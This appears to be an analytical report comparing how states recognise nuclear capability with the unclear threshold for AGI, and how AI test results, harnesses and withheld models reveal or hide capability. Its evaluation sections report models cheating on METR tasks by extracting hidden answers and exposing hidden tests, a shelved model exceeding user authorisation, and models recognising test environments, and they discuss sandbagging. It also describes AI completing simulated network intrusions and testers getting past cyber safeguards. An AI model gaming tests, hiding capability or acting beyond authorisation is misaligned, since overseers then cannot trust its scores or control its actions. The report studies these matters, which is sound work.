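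In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash that may have been a nuclear test by South Africa, Israel or both. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. Some American intelligence analysts disagreed. Later researchers found support for a nuclear explosion in underwater sound recordings and in radioactive iodine from the thyroids of Australian sheep.

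If it was a test, nobody has established who conducted it. Hymans and Gratias see considerable circumstantial evidence for South Africa, but de Klerk denied that his country had ever tested. Hamidi states in one passage that Israel was responsible and in another calls this an allegation. Hymans points out that if Israel took part, it is no longer an exception to the rule that nuclear states test first. But an unclaimed explosion could at most have reassured the engineers behind it, because other governments could not tell whose capability it had demonstrated.

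### Claims that ran ahead of the weapon

Many American officials already believed that North Korea had nuclear weapons when it declared so in February 2005. James Kelly, who had recently left his post as the top American diplomat for East Asia, said that year that a test "would just tell us what we already know". When North Korea did test a weapon in 2006, the explosion was weak, which suggested that these officials had known less about its weapons than they thought.

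The mistaken belief may still have protected North Korea. Hymans notes that commentators on the left and right thought its supposed weapons helped explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and not North Korea. If they were right, North Korea gained some deterrence from bombs it may not have had. But it could also shell Seoul with conventional artillery, which gave Washington a strong reason for caution with or without a nuclear threat.

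Iran claimed nuclear status without claiming a weapon. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called it a nuclear state in 2006, when it had enriched uranium to a low level, and again in 2010, when it had reached 20 percent. By 2012 American and Israeli leaders disagreed about when to use force. President Obama said he would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, and Israeli officials set the limit at 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran could have enriched that amount into material for one bomb in one to two months.

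Obama's position made sense only if outsiders would notice when Iran built a weapon. Hymans and Gratias argued that they would, because Iran would test it. In their account, Israel could do without a test because it had French technical help, institutions that kept secrets, American cooperation and no nuclear-armed neighbor. Iran had none of these advantages. It also tested its missiles often, launching 35 medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012. That record is some evidence that Iran would test a nuclear weapon too, but a missile launch was much less likely than a nuclear explosion to lead to war.

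Events never clearly showed whether their forecast was right. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could acquire a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Iran was widely seen as a threshold state after it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. In February 2024 a former head of its atomic energy organization compared its progress to having made the separate parts of a car. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began broader attacks in February 2026. Iran had not tested a device, and Levite and Dalton still class it among the states that explored nuclear weapons without acquiring them.

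Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran, and may have prompted the attacks. Levite and Dalton think its leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had left them vulnerable. The attacks also show a practical limit of Hymans's preferred marker, a first test. It may be the best evidence that a state has the bomb, but a government that wants to prevent this has to act before a test, on weaker evidence.

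### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Even after a successful test, rivals were uncertain about the size and quality of a state's nuclear force. India needed at least another year of work after its 1998 tests before it could credibly claim to have a nuclear force. The largest known errors concerned the Soviet Union. Its atomic and hydrogen bomb tests had removed any serious doubt about its weapons by the mid-1950s, but American analysts then greatly overestimated its ability to deliver them.

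At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew some of its new long-range bombers past the crowd twice, so that Western observers counted 28 aircraft when there were about 18. The following year, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but it had fewer than 200. American U-2 spy planes began flying over Soviet territory in July 1956, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than the projections implied. By then Congress had voted extra money for American bombers.

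The debate then shifted from bombers to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik in October. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually say that about four missiles were deployed at the time.

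Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength to win concessions. His boasts may have given him some leverage over Berlin, but they also helped to justify a large American missile program. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead, and many historians see Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year partly as an attempt to catch up. The Soviet missile test of 1957 had demonstrated a real capability, but Americans overestimated how many missiles would follow. They corrected the error by photographing bases.

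### How much of the contrast with AI survives

Recognition as a nuclear power has not depended only on testing. Israel came to be regarded as one without an acknowledged test, while India waited decades after its first explosion for broader acceptance. The contrast with AI is therefore less sharp than it seems, and the lack of a public test for AI does not show that states cannot use it to deter each other. Spies, leaks or defectors might convince a government that a rival has advanced AI, as they helped convince others that Israel had the bomb.

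A nuclear state could end doubts about whether it had a working bomb by exploding one. Pakistan did so in 1998, and South Africa planned to do so if private disclosure failed. A state with a very capable AI system has no equivalent way to prove what it has.

The closest nuclear parallel to AI is probably Iran before the attacks, when other governments had to estimate from partial evidence how near it was to a decisive capability and decide whether to act first. But experts agreed on what a nuclear bomb was and roughly how much uranium it required. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for AGI, and no one knows how many chips or how much data it would take to reach it.

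## Why is there no agreed moment at which AGI has been achieved?

Physicists knew roughly what a working atomic bomb would do before they tested one in July 1945, so there was no dispute afterwards about whether the explosion counted. AI researchers have no comparable description of what AGI would do. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI said he believed his company had reached AGI, while a prominent critic said the model in question fell short. Such disputes are partly about what a system can do, but also about which abilities AGI requires and how good a system has to be at them.

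### What each definition would count as success

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this definition, someone would have to measure how much paid work a system can take over. The charter does not say whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages.

Small differences in how a milestone is worded can greatly change when experts expect it to be reached. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys of experts on two milestones that sound nearly the same. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

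In 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. Its researchers rate how general a system is separately from how well it performs, so AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, ranks as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the levels for general systems. Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to match the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. Levels 3 and 4 raise this to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. Aguilera Briones notes that Level 2 comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Under DeepMind's scheme, the systems of about 2024 ranked one level lower, at "Emerging".

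Assigning a level to a newer system requires a list of tasks and good measurements of how well skilled adults perform them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, concludes that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of the human abilities that an AGI should match, which is a step toward a test that could assign levels.

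*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that thinks at least as well, and across as wide a range, as a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, based on a psychological theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percent to a total score, and 100 percent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent.

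That score leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100 percent without meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Another system might take over most paid work while failing the tests for one of the ten abilities.

The total also depends on how one combines the ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate at everything, and varies how heavily weak abilities count. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so using the geometric mean of its ten scores (the tenth root of their product) instead of the ordinary average would lower its total from 57 percent to zero.

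Forecasters need criteria that outsiders can check, so that someone can decide who predicted correctly. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when developers will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person. It must also reach set scores on a question-answering test and a programming test, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, requires success at a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, among other things. These criteria are much more precise than the charter's, but they reflect what seemed difficult when forecasters wrote them in about 2020. AI has since become very good at exams and programming, and the model car task has no obvious relevance to governments.

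### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared OpenAI's charter with the company's own test results. Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 percent for its predecessor, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. It scored 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating workflows with several steps. These results suggest Astra can do a good deal of office work on its own, but they don't show that it outperforms people at most of it.

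| What counts as AGI | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| Beating a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Yes, judging by its results in mathematics and programming |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Unproven, because test scores do not show how much paid work it can take over |
| DeepMind's Level 2: matching the median skilled adult at most tasks | Open to argument until someone makes the comparison with skilled adults |
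| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on all ten abilities | Only if it has closed every gap that GPT-5 had, including long-term memory |
| Metaculus's general AI: four tests, one of them with a robot | No, because OpenAI launched it as software without a robot |

Aguilera Briones found a similar spread with evidence from 2024 and 2025. He checked the claim in the first row of the table, that AI counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against six families of definitions. Only the family based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on levels, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The economic definitions could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth family rules out yes-or-no verdicts. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that nobody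 has yet repeated the exercise independently.

He expects the disagreement to outlast further progress, because the definitions measure different things. One counts finished tasks, for example, and another measures how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar one. A better model will score higher on several of these measures, but higher scores don't settle which measure to use. Even the ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, said that Astra's near-perfect result in one of two setups was not proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's reason is that closed puzzles do not capture real-world complexity.

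### Why the abilities do not arrive together

AI improves unevenly, so a system can meet different definitions of AGI at different times. In people, many abilities go together. An accountant who can prepare a tax return can almost certainly remember last week's meeting. AI models acquire abilities more separately, depending on what their developers can train them on. Developers have vast amounts of text and computer code, and a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so a model can practice millions of times. Developers have far fewer records of how someone runs a project for several months, and it is harder to judge whether a model has done that well.

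Memory is a particular problem. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from a day's work as an employee does, although the software around it can save notes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Astra's results were also uneven. It helped to improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers, but scored well under half on automating workflows.

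Under a strict definition, therefore, AGI is achieved only when developers repair the system's last weakness. By then the system would probably be far better than any person at many other things, some of which might matter a great deal to a rival state. OpenAI says that Astra has crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety rules, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. A foreign government would have good reason to worry about that ability even if it was certain that Astra was not AGI. The threshold is also easier to define than AGI, although OpenAI both wrote it and decided that its model had crossed it.

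### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the lack of an agreed moment matters little. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argued that AI will not have sudden effects when it reaches any particular level of capability, because businesses first have to develop useful products and reorganize their work around them, which can take decades. They contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was unmistakable and whose power did not depend on businesses learning to use them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country that builds AGI slightly before its rival gains much less than one that is better at using AI.

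Earlier technologies give this view some support. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not make large productivity gains until the 1920s, after many owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that a state's ability to adopt such technologies widely often matters more than its ability to invent them.

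This evidence comes from whole economies, however, and is weaker for some military uses. A government that wants to break into a rival's computer networks may need only a small team with a capable model and enough chips to run it. It does not have to retrain its workforce. Defending those networks may take longer, because many separate organizations have to repair their own systems. If so, slow diffusion could favor an attacker for a time.

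Other researchers reply that one threshold would matter a great deal, the point at which AI can do the work of AI researchers. Each improvement in AI would then help produce the next, without waiting for the rest of the economy. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition under which progress would speed up. Suppose that each doubling of the total research effort to date doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that more efficient software means proportionally more research. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *r* is less than 1, each takes longer, and progress slows down even though research is fully automated.

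Eth and Davidson thought the limited evidence pointed to a value of *r* above 1. But *r* is hard to measure, and researchers also need chips to run experiments, and adding AI workers would not supply more chips. Eth and Davidson disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about whether such shortages would stop the acceleration early.

Even if Eth and Davidson are right, outsiders might not see AI cross this threshold, because companies can hand research over to AI one task at a time, on their own computers. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models had significantly helped to supervise. The public learned this only because OpenAI chose to mention it, and outsiders cannot tell from it how close the company is to automating the rest of its research.

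### Who can declare it, and what they stand to gain

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years their agreement contained a clause that could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration, which could have cost it a great deal of money.

The companies changed the test as the stakes grew. The software developer Simon Willison, who has traced the clause's history, quotes a report on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The documents tied AGI to a system's ability to earn the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. An accountant might be able to check this figure, but it measures a company's business at least as much as its technology. A less capable model with many customers could reach it before a more capable one that its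 developer kept secret.

According to OpenAI, a new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025 required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI also said that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft (2025) added that OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. This was probably the closest anyone had come to an official procedure for recognizing AGI, but only the two companies had agreed to it.

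Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft, both with expert legal advice, found it easier to remove AGI from their contract than to settle what it meant. Under the agreement of April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and PPC Land reports that these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up its exclusive rights in return for certainty, "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

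OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September, "Welcome to the AGI era", but by then his statement no longer affected Microsoft's rights or payments. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company made no formal claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

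Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived. His company profits when developers and governments believe that more chips will bring more powerful AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He called the declaration an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and said that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition. Brockman welcomed Huang's statement and said an AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor, whereas a government announcing its first nuclear test would have had to identify a specific event.

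No public authority had the job of deciding whether AGI had been achieved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, pointed out that the American government review Brockman cited is voluntary and does not clear models for release, and that Europe has no check before release. Officials who review a model's safety also do not need to decide whether it is AGI.

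The US government has made the vocabulary more confusing by calling all AI "super intelligence" (SI). In September 2026, the White House said that President Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The two countries also set up a regular SI dialogue and a channel for reporting SI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

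Trump later told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI during his visit to China and had agreed that guardrails would be good, "at least on a minimal basis". When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. On 20 November he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

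A loose term can help diplomats, because they can begin talking without first agreeing on a threshold, but it is less helpful to intelligence analysts. If an American official boasted of leading the world in superintelligence, Chinese analysts would have to use other evidence to work out whether the official was describing today's chatbots or claiming a decisive breakthrough.

### Would a rival notice?

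Threshold observability is how well outsiders can tell that a rival has crossed a decisive level of capability. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman names it as one of the first differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligence. He thinks many people wrongly assume great powers will know how far their competitors have advanced. His counterexamples are the launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the more recent shock at how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek had built capable models.

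In 1949, air filters on American aircraft picked up radioactive evidence of the Soviet bomb. Rehman considers it unlikely that anything will reveal superintelligence in a similar way. He expects that neither side will have good enough intelligence about the other to tell when it has crossed the threshold, or when its AI has begun to improve itself in earnest. He also expects people to accept only gradually that superintelligence exists, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. Some American officials resisted even the radioactive evidence of 1949, and evidence about AI would be much easier to doubt.

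Rehman's two examples, Sputnik and DeepSeek's models, both surprised Americans, but both were public. Anyone could track the satellite, and anyone with enough computing power could download DeepSeek's models and test them. These cases show that governments can fail to predict an advance. They are weaker evidence of whether a government would recognize a decisive system that its rival kept secret, which is the harder task and the one that worries Rehman most.

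The argument also assumes that there is a threshold to miss. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects spread slowly, a government that fails to notice its rival's first AGI may still have years to respond as the effects appear in factories, laboratories and armed forces. Rehman takes slow diffusion seriously, but he also allows for a "wonder weapon", an AI system that could break through cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command of its forces. Late recognition would be most dangerous in that case, because a government that had missed the warning signs might first learn of the system when its rival used it, much as Japan learned of the atomic bomb.

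## How much do AI test results and product releases reveal?

Governments can learn something about a rival's AI before the rival uses it against them. Developers publish test scores and sell access to many of their models, and outside organizations test some of those models. But a score depends on the tester's decisions as well as on the model, and developers decide which of their closed models outsiders may test.

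### How testers arrive at a score

If a test's tasks are too easy, every strong model scores close to 100 percent and the test can't rank them. If the answers are already online, a model may have been trained on them, which raises its score without making it better at new problems. OpenAI had this concern about a test of whether Astra could exploit software flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages.

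Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Developers save versions called checkpoints during training, and a later checkpoint may be much stronger. They also add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can lower a score just as inability does. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from special access called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company flags as potentially high risk. A foreign intelligence service with an ordinary account might therefore be testing a more cautious model than OpenAI's own staff use.

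The next step is elicitation, in which the tester writes the instructions and sets up a harness. The harness is the software that passes information to the model, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much it can remember. It may also supply tools, such as one that lets the model run its own code to check its work.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and a higher token limit gives a model more chances to recover from a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter cyber tests so that it can compare models from different years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this understates what the newest models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest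 tasks every time under the limit, and all six every time without it. AISI has also found that higher limits change how fast the whole field appears to be advancing.

Finally, the tester grades the attempts, deciding whether to count only complete solutions or give credit for partial progress, and how to treat attempts that break the rules. Many tests also compare the model with people. AISI rates its tasks by how long a human expert would need, but it has timed experts on only some of them and estimates the time for most.

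A high score shows that a model can do at least that much, provided that the tester has ruled out leaked answers and cheating. A low score may only reflect a poor harness or a small budget, either of which can hide an ability. A developer can underestimate its own model for the same reason. Pakistan's leaders were apparently unsure whether their untested bomb would work, and a developer may be just as unsure of what its model could do with a better harness.

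### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so the score depends on how fast the model learns as well as whether it wins.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the foundation's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the system summarizes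 a long record and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The foundation tested Astra both ways, and published both sets of results on the day OpenAI began releasing the model. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting the record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

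| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, which is hard to explain as a difference in the model's capability.

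TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

Which score a government should use depends on what it wants to know. To compare models from two countries, it needs the same harness for both, so the Standard result is more useful. To judge how dangerous one model could be, it should assume that the owner will use the best available setup. The foundation could not read the reasoning that the adapter preserved, but it could check every move Astra made, so there is little reason to dismiss the higher score.

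### When a model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by what it calls a time horizon. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time that a task takes a skilled person, the curve has roughly this form:

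*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not mean the model works for ten hours.

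METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use for grading.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the horizon exceeded 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no results left.

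The long tasks account for much of this spread. If a model fails them, the curve drops to 50 percent within the range METR has tested. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has to extend the curve beyond its longest tasks, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation from tasks that take a day at most.

METR's usual rule makes sense for an employer that wants working software. A rival government might see it differently, because a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown some skill at breaking into computer systems. METR leaves that skill out if it counts the attempt as a failure, and treats it as programming ability if it counts the attempt as a success. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

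OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this requirement had changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. Officials in Beijing would have even more reason to be cautious about a reassuring result that an American company had reviewed.

### Attacking a simulated company

AISI's cyber ranges are probably the closest thing to an independent test of a dangerous AI capability. They are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI sets the budget and runs competing companies' models on the same network, so no company evaluates its own model. AISI still needs the companies' cooperation to test closed models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary.

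One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Along the way, the model has to survey the network, steal login details, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs. It has standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

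In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete the whole attack. Across ten attempts it finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which did better and also solved a second range that no model had solved before, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

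In December AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, where the designers planted a route to the database, Zero Energy has no planted route, and its defenses are stronger.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
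| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints had been equally good, a gap as wide as 3 against 6 would still arise by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success at Cooling Tower is probably better evidence that it was stronger. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the Zero Energy results, since Sol failed every time and both versions of Astra succeeded in every run they finished.

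AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Specialists at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. But a setup error helped the models. It gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details, according to an AISI explanation quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

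*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A government that learned only that both models had solved the range would miss this difference, which affects how many attacks a state could afford to run at once.

The simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. It was also smaller than most real company networks and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had turned off a Windows feature there that helps protect login details. AISI also ran the OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards.

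Other omissions may have made the models look weaker than they are. For example, nobody guided them during the attack. AISI also thinks larger budgets or better harnesses could improve the results. Real networks also often contain old equipment that is easier to attack than anything in Zero Energy.

In September the security company Irregular tested something AISI had left out, whether Astra could evade detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 52 percent, almost the same as Sol's 51 percent, and reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra may have improved a lot at breaking in but not much at staying hidden. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the December results did not show a model could evade a capable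 security team. Haigh still thought the newest models could possibly, and perhaps probably, break into some British company networks on their own.

### What developers keep out of view

All these scores describe models that developers chose to show to someone. A developer may deploy a new model internally to write code, look for security flaws or help train its successor long before customers can buy it. A rival that follows only commercial products will learn of each advance late.

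It is hard to say how long developers have a model before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Recent delays are harder to measure because developers keep replacing checkpoints and do not routinely announce when their staff began using each one. The date of an outside test gives only a minimum for the delay. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, Diario TI reports, and OpenAI released it only days later, but the company must have had the model for longer than that. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview also shows that a model can improve considerably without getting a new name.

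Developers sometimes publish the output of a model they have not released. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from one such model. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, so other mathematicians could verify those results without relying on the company. But outsiders could not tell from the manuscripts how often the model had failed, how much computing it had used or what it could do outside mathematics.

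A developer can also restrict a model to selected customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group, and The Decoder reports that these partners received the stronger checkpoint too. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale although its results on AISI's tests were similar. A rival can't infer much about a model's strength from whether it is on general sale, because companies differ in how much risk they accept and how they want customers to see them.

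A company can also sell a model but withhold some of its functions. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests that approved users can make. In response to AISI's December results, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But safeguards may not hide an ability for long. AISI's researchers needed six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber requests, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the protections, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. A foreign intelligence service could try to get around the safeguards on any model on public sale, but not on one that stays inside the company.

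Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In internal tests, it had not reliably kept to what users had authorized it to do. The problem was its behavior rather than its ability, and canceling the public release did not by itself stop OpenAI from using it internally. Foreign analysts who counted only released products would have missed the model if nobody had talked to the press.

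### Understatement and exaggeration

Sandbagging means showing less capability than one has. A model may do it by underperforming on a test, or its owner may do it by understating or withholding results.

A model could deliberately underperform on a test only if it could tell that it was being tested, and evidence is growing that models can. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. An AI agent that AISI placed in a closed-off test system worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Neither finding shows that a model held back, and Sol's cheating was an attempt to score higher. But both make it harder to assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere.

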